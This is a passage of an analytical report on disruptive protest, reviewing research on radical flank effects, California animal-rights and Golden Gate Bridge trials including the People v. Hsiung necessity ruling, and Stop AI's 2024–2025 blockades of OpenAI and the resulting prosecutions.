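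Donations are good evidence of support because they cost people money, but it is hard to tell cause from effect in a historical record. Radical groups might be responding to the moderates' success, for instance by escalating when a rival gets all the attention. Researchers have since turned to experiments, in which they decide who reads about which protest.

The best-known experiments tested how people react to the disruptive protesters themselves and their cause. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. Americans recruited online read about protests that were either moderate or extreme, meaning harmful, highly disruptive or both. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, and the extreme protests included blocked highways and vandalism.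 Extreme protest lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. Participants considered such protests immoral, felt less connected to the protesters, and so identified less with the movement.

Sympathizers reacted in much the same way. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of protesters who held up cars on their way to a Trump rally. In a separate pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use such tactics. Willer told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the activists generally expected the tactics to increase popular support.

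Two of the same researchers then tested the effect on moderate groups. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each person read about two invented groups in the same movement. The first group's tactics and aims were each either moderate or radical, depending on the version the person received. The second group was moderate and the same for everyone, so any difference in how people rated it must have come from the first group.

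The moderate group gained support when the radical group used radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, it rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and people's stated willingness to sign the group's petition or attend its event rose from 48.9 to 53.1. These effects are small, each about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group was 0.95 points lower when it used radical tactics, a loss about four times the moderate group's gain. Support for broader climate policies did not change.

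The radical groups in these experiments went further than Just Stop Oil or Stop AI. One group doused streets with animal blood and entrails, and some of its members advocated violence. The other threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants also read about the moderate group right after the radical one, which the researchers acknowledge may have exaggerated the contrast. Radical aims, unlike radical tactics, made almost no difference to how participants saw the moderate group. If the same holds for AI, Stop AI's sweeping demands would do little to make PauseAI look reasonable, and any such effect would have to come from its blockades.

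### Before and after the motorway protests

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that tested the effect in a real campaign, Just Stop Oil's motorway protests of November 2022. Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the survey, had learned the protest dates in advance. The polling company YouGov questioned a representative sample of 1,741 people three days before the protests began and reached 1,415 of them again afterward.

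Support for Friends of the Earth, a large and conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. A United Nations climate conference opened the day before the protests and could have caused the rise, so the researchers checked whether people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also warmed to Friends of the Earth. They found that for each extra point of awareness, support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.09 points and identification with it by 0.14. Chance alone would rarely produce links this strong (*p* = 0.007 and 0.004).

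If we take these figures at face value, the effect is real but small. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points because most people already knew of Just Stop Oil. Multiplying that rise by 0.09 gives an increase in support of about 0.02 points, compared with an actual increase of 0.06. By this calculation, the protests explain about a third of the increase, or less than one percentage point.

They may explain even less, because someone who becomes more aware of Just Stop Oil in a fortnight has probably been reading more news, including news about the climate conference. Social Change Lab replies that such a person should then also have become more favorable to climate policies, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to slightly lower policy support, a result well within the range of chance. This reply is fair but incomplete, since news about climate campaigning could make people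 like Friends of the Earth without changing their minds about policy. Asking about both organizations in one survey may also have made the contrast between them more obvious than it is in daily life.

Some results also suggested that the protests polarized people. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil supported climate policies less if they felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, and more if they felt a strong one. But this pattern was clear only in people's overall attitudes. The changes over the fortnight were in the same direction but too weak to count as evidence, so the protests may have had little to do with the pattern.

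### Newer studies

Later research has made the benefit to moderates look less dependable. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment on 8,001 people representative of the French population, about three times as many as in the two American experiments combined. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation, or damage to infrastructure. Those who read about the extreme protests were less supportive of the activists and of climate policies than a control group, and less willing to join the climate movement. These drops were larger for more extreme protests. The extreme protests did not increase support for a moderate climate group.

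The French result also bears on an objection to the earlier American experiments. James Ozden, one of the researchers behind the motorway survey, points out in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that an experiment shows everyone a protest, while outside the experiment a disruptive protest gets far more coverage than a quiet one. It may therefore persuade more people in total, even if it persuades a smaller share of the people who see it. Just Stop Oil's press coverage supports his point about coverage. But the argument only works if seeing a disruptive protest makes people more favorable than seeing nothing. In the French experiment it made them less favorable, and in that case more coverage would do more damage.

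Other studies found less harm to the cause. In two experiments, on 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain, participants disliked climate activists who blockaded and spray-painted property, but the researchers found no loss of support for the wider movement or for climate action (*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, Anthropocene, 2025). A 2025 survey experiment by Philippe Joly and co-authors also found that people disapproved of mass obstruction but that support for the activists' goals did not change significantly. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments on the flank effect. The moderates gained support in one, and in the other the only change was that the radicals lost support.

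A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarized in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radical groups usually affect support for moderates, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. Violence makes a drop in support more likely. Hendrik Meyer, who studies German coverage of climate protest, suspects that blocking roads had a similar effect in Germany because drivers saw it as crossing a moral line.

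The effect may also be brief and depend on people's politics. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, checked against human coders, to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. It compared coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with attitudes to Fridays for Future, which held authorized marches. In the month after a burst of coverage of Last Generation, news articles became more favorable to Fridays for Future, as did readers of left-leaning outlets, while readers of right-leaning outlets became less favorable. The researchers did not find the same benefit over longer periods. People who comment on news sites are unusually opinionated, so the general public may have reacted less strongly.

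On present evidence, disruptive protesters can expect the public to dislike them. It is less certain that their protests harm their cause or help moderate groups.

### Disliked, but not defeated

Many people who dislike a protest do not change their minds about the issue behind it. They have usually held their views on climate change for years, and a blocked road gives them a reason to be angry at the protesters but no new information about the climate. An unpopular group can therefore see its policy adopted if enough people already wanted it.

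It can also help to bring that about. A party has to say something about a subject that is constantly in the news, and it cares most about the voters it hopes to win. Just Stop Oil was eight times as popular with Labour voters as with Conservative ones, though only a minority liked it. The anger of people who would never vote Labour did the party little harm. Notoriety could even help the protesters if a few of the many people who heard of them sent money or joined. *Making a Scene and Making Sense*, on the Commons Library site, summarizes research on Just Stop Oil and the British group Animal Rising that used donations to measure active support. It concludes that disruptive protests are not purely harmful, even when they have no obvious connection to the cause.

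This evidence shows that an unpopular protest can still succeed, but not that unpopularity is a sign of success. A group that treats it as one will not recognize when its protest has failed.

### When the cause is unfamiliar

Nearly all of this evidence comes from causes the public already knew about. When Apollo Surveys polled 120 academics in 2023, 69 percent thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues like climate change, which already have high awareness and support. People know much less about the risk of extinction from AI, and fewer have settled opinions that a bad first impression wouldn't change.

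Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest one reason laboratory experiments tend to find more harm than studies of real campaigns. Laboratory participants usually react to a group they have never heard of, while the public has seen groups like Last Generation many times and may have stopped being shocked. If so, the discouraging laboratory results are the better guide to how people would react to Stop AI, since most would be encountering it for the first time. The occupied office building in the French experiment is also the closest match to Stop AI's sit-ins.

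The flank effect needs a moderate group that people can compare with the radicals. Half of the British public already supported Friends of the Earth before Just Stop Oil's gantry protests, and participants in the experiments read about a moderate group immediately after the radical one. Someone who sees a sit-in at OpenAI on the news may not know that PauseAI exists. With no moderate group to compare with Stop AI, that person may conclude that people who worry about AI tend to block doors. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents can also make the effect negative by persuading the public that the moderate and radical groups are the same. This is easier because Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. If reporters ask about the connection, PauseAI has a good answer in its rule against breaking the law.

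Disruption may still make sense for an unknown group, because a new movement has little support to lose and badly needs attention. The paper reporting the 2020 experiments suggests that such a movement might begin with extreme protests and then turn to moderate ones to keep the public's support. The experiments did not test this sequence, but Just Stop Oil's press coverage suggests that the first stage should be short. Reporters were most willing to quote its members and explain its demand in the first month, before the coverage came to be only about the disruption.

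The choice of target may matter as well. Social Change Lab ran polls in April 2022, when Just Stop Oil was blockading oil depots, and found no fall in support for climate policies. The researchers guess that this was because the protesters were disrupting the oil industry and causing less trouble for everyone else. Stop AI also blocks the companies it opposes, which should annoy fewer people than blocking a motorway. It will probably get less coverage for the same reason.

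## Animal rights and bridge protest trials in California

Members of Direct Action Everywhere (DxE), an animal rights group in Berkeley, were seeking jury trials years before Stop AI existed. Wayne Hsiung left a career at large law firms in 2013 to help found the group, according to *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026). Two of the group's trials ended in acquittals. A third led to an appeals court decision that now governs how California judges treat planned trespass, including at the offices of AI companies.

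### Open rescue

DxE calls its best-known tactic "open rescue". Activists enter a farm without permission, film the animals, carry out any they think urgently need a vet, and publish the footage. The Intercept describes saving the animal as an end in itself, but the group also wants to draw attention to factory farming, especially on farms that advertise themselves as humane. Many members had lost patience with larger animal organizations. The New Republic reports that they thought these organizations had begun to normalize the whole system by campaigning only against particular kinds of abuse.

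Hsiung and others welcomed prosecution because a jury would have to look at conditions the public never sees, and because a favorable ruling might change the legal status of animals. They wanted to plead necessity, and usually compared their actions to breaking into a car to save a suffocating dog.

Justin Marceau, a law professor at the University of Denver, told The Intercept that even Hsiung's 2023 conviction was "less a setback than an opportunity" to argue the question on appeal. He had a point, since only a conviction can reach an appeals court. But a group that sees both acquittals and convictions as useful will find it hard to recognize a defeat.

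| Trial | What the activists did | Charges | What the jury heard about the animals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. George, Utah, 2022 | Took two piglets from a Smithfield farm | Burglary and theft | That the piglets were sick and had no commercial value | Acquitted |
| Merced County, 2023 | Took two chickens from a slaughterhouse truck | Theft | That the birds were sick and had no commercial value | Acquitted |
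| Sonoma County, 2023 | Entered an egg farm and a duck farm in large groups | Trespass and felony conspiracy to trespass | Very little, because the judge barred nearly all footage of cruelty | Convicted on three counts of four |
| Sonoma County, 2025 | Took four chickens from a Petaluma slaughterhouse | Felony and misdemeanor charges | No necessity defense | Convicted |

### Why the first juries acquitted

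Hsiung and Paul Picklesimer were tried in Utah for taking two piglets, Lily and Lizzie. Faunalytics' *Effective Legal Strategies For Defending Animal Activists* uses their trial to show that when a judge rules out moral arguments, defendants can still dispute the technical elements of the crime, such as their intent or the value of the property. The Utah defendants showed that a sick piglet was worth nothing to the company, so taking it caused no loss. The same argument worked in Merced County, where Hsiung led the defense as a lawyer.

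The winning argument was an odd one for an animal rights group because it treated the animals as worthless property. But it gave the defendants a legal reason to tell the jury how ill the animals were, and jurors also learned something about the farm from that evidence.

Juries did not always acquit activists who took sick animals. In 2021 a North Carolina jury convicted Hsiung of larceny and breaking and entering after he took an ill baby goat from a farm. He received a suspended sentence and a year's probation.

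Prosecutors in Sonoma County seem to have learned from the acquittals. Cassie King, a DxE organizer, told The Intercept that the prosecutors dropped the theft and burglary charges a week before Hsiung's trial and went ahead with trespass and conspiracy. A trespass charge did not require proof that anyone had taken anything of value, so the birds' health was no longer directly relevant.

### Sonoma County, 2023

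The charges came from two protests. On May 29, 2018, Hsiung led several hundred activists to Sunrise Farms, which kept about 800,000 hens. He carried a written opinion from Hadar Aviram, a criminal law professor, who thought the rescue was lawful. An owner told the activists to leave, but they walked past him and removed several chickens from a barn.

On June 3, 2019, other activists took ducks from Reichardt Duck Farm and locked themselves by the neck to the processing line, which unexpectedly started moving. Workers stopped it before anyone was seriously hurt. Hsiung disapproved of lockdowns and did not join this one, but he had given the activists legal advice, and he led a vigil outside the farm later that day.

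Hsiung represented himself. Judge Laura Passaglia ruled out necessity, saying that harm to animals "is not contemplated in a necessity defense", according to the transcript in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025). But she let him argue that he had made an honest mistake about section 597e of the California Penal Code, which allows people to enter property to feed or water an impounded animal that has gone without for more than 12 hours.

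The jurors watched video of the Sunrise protest but saw almost none of DxE's footage of sick and injured birds. The group complained that prosecution witnesses could therefore testify that the farms treated their animals humanely, while the defense could show footage to contradict them only a few times.

On November 2, 2023, after six days of deliberation, the jury convicted Hsiung of trespass at both farms and of felony conspiracy at Sunrise, but could not agree on the conspiracy charge at Reichardt. Pardo reports in *Sonoma County Jury Convicts Animal Rights Leader In Farm Trespass Case* that officers took him into custody immediately. Roemer writes that Hsiung served about half of a 90-day sentence, and Hsiung's newsletter, The Simple Heart, gives 38 days.

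Hsiung was the only defendant left by then. Although the movement wanted trials, nearly everyone who was offered a way to avoid one took it. The police had arrested hundreds of people at the two protests, and many chose diversion programs that would clear their charges. Of the six people charged with felonies, four accepted plea deals and prosecutors dropped the case against another.

In 2025, a jury similarly convicted Zoe Rosenberg of felony and misdemeanor charges after the court refused to let her plead necessity, according to Our Hen House's *The Hen Report* (2025).

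### Two of the twelve jurors

Marceau and a colleague tried to contact every juror from Hsiung's trial, but only two agreed to an interview. The University of Denver Animal Law Program's *Sonoma Trial Juror Interviews* contains both interviews. Two volunteers cannot represent a jury of twelve, and Marceau, who later became Hsiung's lead lawyer on appeal, sometimes suggested an interpretation for the juror to accept. The two jurors also remembered the first vote differently. One recalled two or three jurors voting not guilty on every count, while the other recalled about half voting guilty and the rest undecided.

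Still, the interviews give a rare view of jurors trying to separate a cause from a charge. The first juror was sympathetic to Hsiung and thought it unfair to convict him for what other people had done at Reichardt. When the prosecutor mentioned aiding and abetting, the juror thought, "that's ridiculous". But during deliberations the jurors read the definition, which included facilitating a crime, and rewatched the video of the vigil. In it, after an ambulance took one activist away, Hsiung told the crowd that the man would want them to continue the work, then asked people to bring food and water to those sitting at the gates. The juror concluded that "going by the letter of the law" this was aiding and abetting, and voted to convict.

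Both jurors said the jury argued for days over what words meant. It spent a long time on whether Hsiung had "promoted" the trespass, and on how his belief that a statute gave him a defense could matter even though it did not. Two jurors holding out on the Sunrise conspiracy charge changed their votes after a court reporter read back testimony from Almira Tanner, the DxE activist who later questioned the 3.5 percent rule. She had led a group of people who carried flowers and were plainly not there to feed or water hens.

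The jurors' opinion of the witnesses also affected how they applied the law. The prosecutor asked every defense witness whether they were vegan. According to the first juror, the whole jury respected Aviram but thought that someone who wanted an unbiased opinion would have asked a law professor he didn't know. The juror believed the outcome might have been different if Aviram had not been vegan. At Reichardt, Hsiung had also relied on an opinion from Bonnie Klapper, a former federal prosecutor, and this juror thought the extra opinion was enough to suggest good faith.

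The second juror thought that Hsiung was too familiar with his witnesses, that some of them seemed to treat the trial as a joke, and that Hsiung might have done better with a lawyer. This juror had spent six "agonizing" days trying to reach the right decision and resented supporters who said afterward that the trial was rigged. The first juror said a supporter had "liked" a juror's Facebook post during deliberations, apparently by accident, which made several jurors worry that activists were looking them up.

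The first juror had never heard of jury nullification. When Marceau explained it, the juror remembered a fellow juror who had refused on conscience to convict anyone for standing on a driveway, and who had come close to nullification without knowing the term. But about half the jury, by this account, had little sympathy for Hsiung from the start. They thought the protest was "not about saving chickens, it's about making a statement."

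### The appeal

On April 30, 2026, the California Court of Appeal reversed two of Hsiung's three convictions, one for felony conspiracy at Sunrise and one for trespassing at Reichardt with intent to interfere with a business. It upheld the third, for refusing to leave Sunrise. The full opinion, *People v. Hsiung*, is on the website of the Animal Legal & Historical Center (2026).

The reversals depended on what each crime requires a defendant to intend. To convict someone of refusing to leave private property, a jury only has to find that the person deliberately stayed after being told to go. The other two charges require a further purpose. Under the precedents the court relied on, a conspirator must intend to break the law, so someone who honestly but wrongly believes the plan is lawful lacks the required intent.

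Passaglia had told the jurors that they could consider only a mistake about the feeding statute. She had also ordered all mentions of necessity redacted from the lawyers' opinions, although she acknowledged that the opinions were mostly about necessity. The appeals court held that Hsiung had a right to show the jury that he sincerely, though wrongly, thought necessity made the rescues lawful. It left the question of whether he really had believed this to a jury at any retrial.

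The attorney general's office objected that the decision made "a defendant's own moral code a defense". That overstates it, because the defense requires an honest mistake about the law and doesn't cover a person who knows the law forbids an act but thinks it right anyway. But jurors may find it hard to tell such a mistake from a moral conviction. Both sides asked the California Supreme Court to take the case. On July 29 it refused, and also refused to remove the opinion's status as precedent (Supreme Court of California's *Results from the petition conference of 7/29/2026* (2026)).

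The court rejected Hsiung's necessity defense because there was no emergency. The judges cited a dictionary that defines an emergency as an unforeseen situation calling for immediate action. The activists had obtained legal advice, hired a veterinarian to review their footage, trained teams, and timed both protests to coincide with an annual animal rights conference. Hsiung had said that "these were not hasty decisions". The court did not adopt Passaglia's view that the defense never covers animals, and noted that neither it nor the state's supreme court had ever said so.

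They contrasted Hsiung's case with that of a prisoner who could plead necessity because she escaped when other inmates were about to sexually assault her. They also doubted that he had run out of legal options. He had complained to the sheriff and the district attorney many times but had never filed a sworn complaint with a magistrate, who could have been required to issue a search warrant.

### Planning for an emergency

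The decision makes it harder to defend a trespass planned to prevent a wider harm. Organizers of an arrestable action choose a date, train people to stay calm, tell the press and arrange for lawyers. This preparation makes a protest safer, but a prosecutor can now cite it as evidence that there was no emergency.

One can object that the court confused whether a danger is real with whether there is time to prepare for it. If an engineer learns on Monday that a dam will burst on Friday, the danger is no less real because there are four days to prepare. Christopher Berry, a lawyer who supported Hsiung's appeal, made a related argument when he told Roemer that ongoing cruelty remains an emergency if every lawful remedy has failed and the police refuse to act.

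The court's best answer is that a defendant who has time to plan also has time to look for a lawful solution. The engineer can spend those four days warning the authorities. This answer is weaker if the authorities have already refused to act. But a defendant would have to show that every real alternative had failed, and Hsiung could not do that even after dozens of complaints about identifiable farms. Stop AI would have to show the same for a danger that legislators are still debating.

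Defendants in AI cases have the further problem that no California law forbids companies from building AGI. The court said that necessity depends on public policy, which the legislature sets, and it accepted that California policy opposes cruelty to animals. It also cited cases where judges refused the defense because the law protected or permitted what the defendant wanted to stop, including one about a protest at an abortion clinic. A 2025 state law requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Stop AI could cite this law as proof that the state takes the danger seriously, but a prosecutor could reply that the legislature considered the danger and chose to regulate rather than ban.

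The reversals are more useful to such defendants, at least in theory. A person charged with conspiracy, or with trespassing to interfere with a business, could now ask to tell the jury that they honestly believed they acted out of necessity. The court might then admit evidence about extinction if the person had relied on it before the protest. Prosecutors can avoid this by charging only refusal to leave. Simpson (2026), in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, tells farm owners that this offense is easier to prove and can still bring six months in jail, a $1,000 fine and an order to stay away.

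The defense may also weaken over time. Hsiung acted in 2018 and 2019, when a professor could tell him in good faith that necessity might cover a planned rescue. Anyone who gets the same advice now has to explain why they believed it despite a published decision to the contrary.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

Two months after the appeal ruling, a San Francisco jury reached a verdict on seven people who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge. On the morning of April 15, 2024, protesters against American support for Israel stopped their cars across the southbound lanes, and some linked their arms through pipes. They held up traffic for four hours. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins charged 26 people, eight of them with felonies. A judge dismissed one of the felony cases, and the 18 misdemeanor cases ended in diversion or dismissal.

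The jurors in this trial heard a great deal about the cause. Mission Local (2026) reports that the defense evidence included the words of Hind Rajab, a six-year-old Palestinian girl killed in Gaza, and that news and images of the war were central to many defense arguments. One public defender, Nuha Abusamra, told the jury that "the message is their intent". The prosecutor, Angela Roze, distinguished motive from intent, saying that the protesters might have wanted to stop a genocide but intended to stop traffic and knew it was illegal. As part of her evidence, she cited the fact that they had looked up legal justifications beforehand. Hsiung's lawyers had used similar research to argue that he thought his actions were lawful, so either side may use evidence that a protester consulted a lawyer.

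On July 2, 2026, the jury convicted all seven of false imprisonment, obstructing a thoroughfare and unlawful assembly, and convicted one of them of refusing to disperse. These misdemeanors together carried up to about five years in jail for each defendant. The jurors split 10 to 2 for guilt on felony conspiracy, and 11 to 1 for acquittal on trespass with intent to interfere with a business, one of the charges Hsiung had faced. The judge declared a mistrial on both.

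The defense called the outcome a victory. In American Community Media's *‘Moral Conviction is Not Criminal Intent’* (2026), the defense lawyer Shaffy Moeel says the jury decided that criminal law was "the wrong tool" against the protesters. At most two jurors can have agreed with that on the conspiracy charge. The defendants avoided a felony conviction for now, and their lawyers said they would appeal the misdemeanor convictions. Jenkins said only that her office would "consider next steps", while KTVU's *San Francisco 'Golden Gate 26' protesters guilty on misdemeanors* reported that prosecutors intended to seek a new trial date for the deadlocked charges.

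### An injury the jury can see

The defendants in Utah and Merced County could point to particular animals that were already sick when they found them. A veterinarian could describe what was wrong, and jurors could understand why someone might pick up a sick piglet without accepting a forecast or a theory about animal rights. The activists had also helped the animals they carried out, whether or not the rest of the industry changed.

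The bridge protesters could show the jury that people were already suffering terrible injuries, but closing the bridge did not rescue anyone. One of the seven, Bhavika Anandpura, said after the verdict that the protesters had never thought they alone would stop the killing. The jury heard about Gaza for weeks but convicted them of blocking the road.

Someone on trial for blocking OpenAI's door has neither advantage. The defendant cannot point to victims of human extinction because it has not happened, and a blockade that police clear after an hour makes nobody safer. People whom AI has already harmed could testify, but their injuries would not show that AI will cause human extinction.

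Animal activists also have laws they can ask officials to enforce. Our Hen House reports that activists documented severe violations of welfare standards at Ridglan Farms, a major breeder of research beagles, and forced it to shut down. Stop AI cannot film a comparable violation inside an AI company, because the conduct it most objects to is legal.

Jurors may not see a protest as a rescue even when the protesters rescued animals. DxE took birds from the Sonoma farms to a vet, but about half the jury still thought Hsiung mainly wanted to make a statement. A prosecutor would find it easier to argue this about Stop AI, which openly protests to raise awareness.

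## Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI, 2024 to 2025

In October 2024, Stop AI announced that its members would keep blocking OpenAI's gate until a court held them in custody. Prosecutors charged members over four blockades, the first in September 2024, before the announcement, and the last on February 22, 2025. The blockades led to arrests and, after a long wait, a trial. There is little evidence that they slowed OpenAI down or that pressure on the company grew from one blockade to the next.

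### Four blockades

On September 12, 2024, Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, blocked the road in front of OpenAI's offices on Third Street in San Francisco. On September 24 and October 21, they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, on Florida Street. Stop AI gave these dates in a notice inviting supporters to the men's trial, then due in January 2025. Nobody seems to have published how many others took part, how many arrests there were, or how long the road and entrance stayed blocked. In those months the police released the blockers after each arrest, so the two men could come back.

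The February protest is much better documented. KQED reported that Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the company's doors, and invited anyone who agreed to join. Reichstadter told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, the same defense the group meant to use in court. He then ran a steel chain through the front door handles, locked it, and sat down in front of the doors with several others. One was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

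OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters, according to *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, the San Francisco District Attorney's press release about the 2026 trial. The officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them.

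FOX 11 Los Angeles, relying on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported three arrests. The group had said six people would risk arrest. The prosecutors' mention of citations is consistent with this report, because California police commonly arrest people for minor offenses and release them with a written order to appear in court.

| Date | What the group blocked | Turnout | Time blocked | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
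| September 12, 2024 | Road outside OpenAI, Third Street | No count | No record | No count |
| September 24, 2024 | Entrance, Florida Street | No count | No record | No count |
| October 21, 2024 | Entrance, Florida Street | No count | No record | No count |
| February 22, 2025 | Front doors of the headquarters, Third Street | 75 signed up online | No record, but the event was due to last two hours | 3 |

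The February blockade can't have delayed much work, because it took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed. The 2024 blockades fell on weekdays and may have made some employees late. But OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on the day the two men blocked the road, and GPT-4.5 five days after the February protest. Nothing suggests that the blockades caused a significant delay, though a small one would not have changed the release dates, since companies set these well in advance.

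OpenAI did not comment on the February protest at the time or answer KQED's questions about the case that December, so the company has given no account of how the blockades affected it. The blockades do not seem to have discouraged the city's politicians from associating with OpenAI. Sixteen days after the protesters chained the doors, Mayor Daniel Lurie spoke at the opening of the company's new headquarters in the neighborhood.

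### Did repetition build pressure?

Remmelt Ellen, the organizer who had explained the plan, told a critic that activists often build a movement by "ratcheting up" the number of people at their events and the pressure on institutions. By that standard Stop AI made little progress, as the number of defendants rose only from two for the 2024 blockades to three after February.

Turnout may also have grown, but the counts for 2024 are missing, so the two years can't be compared. The figure of 75 for February is the number of people who signed up on Stop AI's event page, and the crowd was probably smaller. Some of them may also have come for a different reason, since the page advertised a "legal protest" demanding justice for Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law and who died in November 2024. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide,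 which his family disputes. Only five people signed up to attend the founders' January trial date.

Stop AI was sensible to advertise a lawful protest while a few volunteers risked arrest, because this gave cautious people a way to take part. If the group had done this several times and counted the crowd each time, there would be turnout figures to compare.

Press coverage also grew unevenly. Most of what is known about the 2024 blockades comes from Stop AI itself. *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr* (Simon and Council, 2025) described the fourth blockade, in February 2025, as "heavily covered", and Transformer was still using it to introduce the group nine months later. The fourth blockade therefore probably got more attention than the first three. But it also involved a chain, a locked headquarters and the death of a whistleblower, any of which could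 explain the difference.

Reichstadter later dated the blockades "from October to February", and Stop AI does not seem to have blocked OpenAI's doors again in 2025. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) lists a monthly protest among the group's activities that year. Television reporters came to at least one demonstration outside OpenAI, in May. ABC7 News' *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence* (2025) connected it to a provision in President Trump's budget bill that threatened AI regulation. A protest can evidently get on the local news without a blockade if it coincides with a political story.

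These blockades are a weak test of the claim that repetition builds pressure. A few people blockaded OpenAI four times in just over five months and then apparently stopped. Weekly blockades might have worked better, but Stop AI did not have enough people for them.

The blockades also don't seem to have recruited many people. According to Morgan, Kaufmyn met the founders at a protest in support of Palestinians and then began going to Stop AI's meetings. Matthew Hall, who became the group's leader, had seen its members handing out red flyers around the Bay Area. KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026) reports that a priest had advised him to look for a community, and he decided to try Stop AI. These are only two people, but they became two of the group's most important members, and neither account credits a blockade with recruiting them.

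One reader of Ellen's post, borrowing from Roger Hallam, defended disruptive protest as "niche marketing" aimed at the few people willing to join the front line, and argued that the authorities lose whether they ignore the protesters or overreact. The authorities in San Francisco did neither, as the police offered to let the protesters use the sidewalk, wrote citations, and left the rest to prosecutors and judges. This prevented a lasting blockade and gave the public little reason for outrage.

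Stop AI also antagonized researchers and donors concerned about AI safety, the people most likely to share its fears. They were its nearest equivalent to the environmentalists who had joined Extinction Rebellion. In February 2025, Transformer reports, a Stop AI protester climbed onto the stage at a conference of effective altruists, many of whom work on AI risk, and called a speaker a murderer. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about AI.

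### The subpoena

The criminal case drew its widest attention before it reached a jury. On November 3, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just sat down on stage at the Sydney Goldstein Theater with Steve Kerr, the coach of the Golden State Warriors. A man from the second row jumped onto the stage and said he had a subpoena for Altman. The host, Manny Yekutiel, stepped between them, took the paper and passed it to a security official. The audience booed as guards led the man out.

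Stop AI took credit overnight. The next day, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office confirmed to Simon and Council that the man was its investigator. He had lawfully served Altman as a potential witness, after earlier attempts at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal. Under California's rules, the service was valid even though Altman never took the paper.

The confrontation "quickly went viral" at a time when the group's campaign was gaining some momentum, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. National outlets covered it, as did the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune in *Sam Altman served with subpoena during live talk with Steve Kerr* (2025).

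Much of this coverage was about the scene in the theater. The Pakistani paper ran its article under "Pop Culture & Art", and The Daily Beast's headline, *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage*, does not mention the trial. But some reports also explained the reason for the subpoena. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* connected it to the blockades and quoted Stop AI's statement that it was trying to slow OpenAI down in the "attempted murder of everyone".

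Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades were the reason Altman had been served. There would have been no subpoena without criminal charges, but a single prosecution would have been enough, so the subpoena is a poor argument for repeated blockades. The publicity also depended on Altman's fame and on an awkward moment in front of a large audience, which the group could not expect to happen again.

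Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On November 21, Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the eventual trial judge, and in December the court quashed it, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

### The cost of coming back

After one of Reichstadter's arrests, a judge ordered him to keep away from OpenAI's premises. On December 3, 2025, he announced on X that he would continue to protest there. Police arrested him outside the headquarters the next evening for allegedly violating the order, and on December 5 he was still being held in the county jail without bond.

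In a sense, this was what the plan in Ellen's original post called for. But it had taken almost 14 months, and Reichstadter had left Stop AI that August. (In April 2026 the group said it had removed him, Fortune reported.) He was also in jail for allegedly going near the building, a less striking offense than blocking its doors. Before any jury has heard the case, a stay-away order can make it a crime for a protester to join even a lawful demonstration at the place it covers.

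The case moved slowly. The founders' first trial date was January 6, 2025, though Stop AI expected a delay of a few weeks. In November 2025, activists and reporters gathered at the courthouse for what Levy's headline called the start of the trial, but at that hearing the court postponed it to December 5, and later to January 29, 2026. Reichstadter and Kaufmyn were still waiting in late February, a year after they had sat down in front of the chained doors.

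Kaufmyn told reporters in November 2025 that she saw a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". By that estimate, a year could be a third or more of the time left.

Delay also made it harder to plan publicity. When the court called Kaufmyn to trial in 2026, she had less than a week's notice. About 20 members came to a press conference beforehand, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, but the reporter described most of the group's events as poorly attended.

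From June 2025, Hall lived in a house with Stop AI's three core members, none of whom had a day job. He told KALW that they argued because they were under a lot of stress and because, apart from wanting to prevent extinction, they "don't actually agree on everything else". He also said that people could become frightened and depressed when they saw no immediate progress. Stop AI's early claim that a small group could easily stop AGI probably made this worse.

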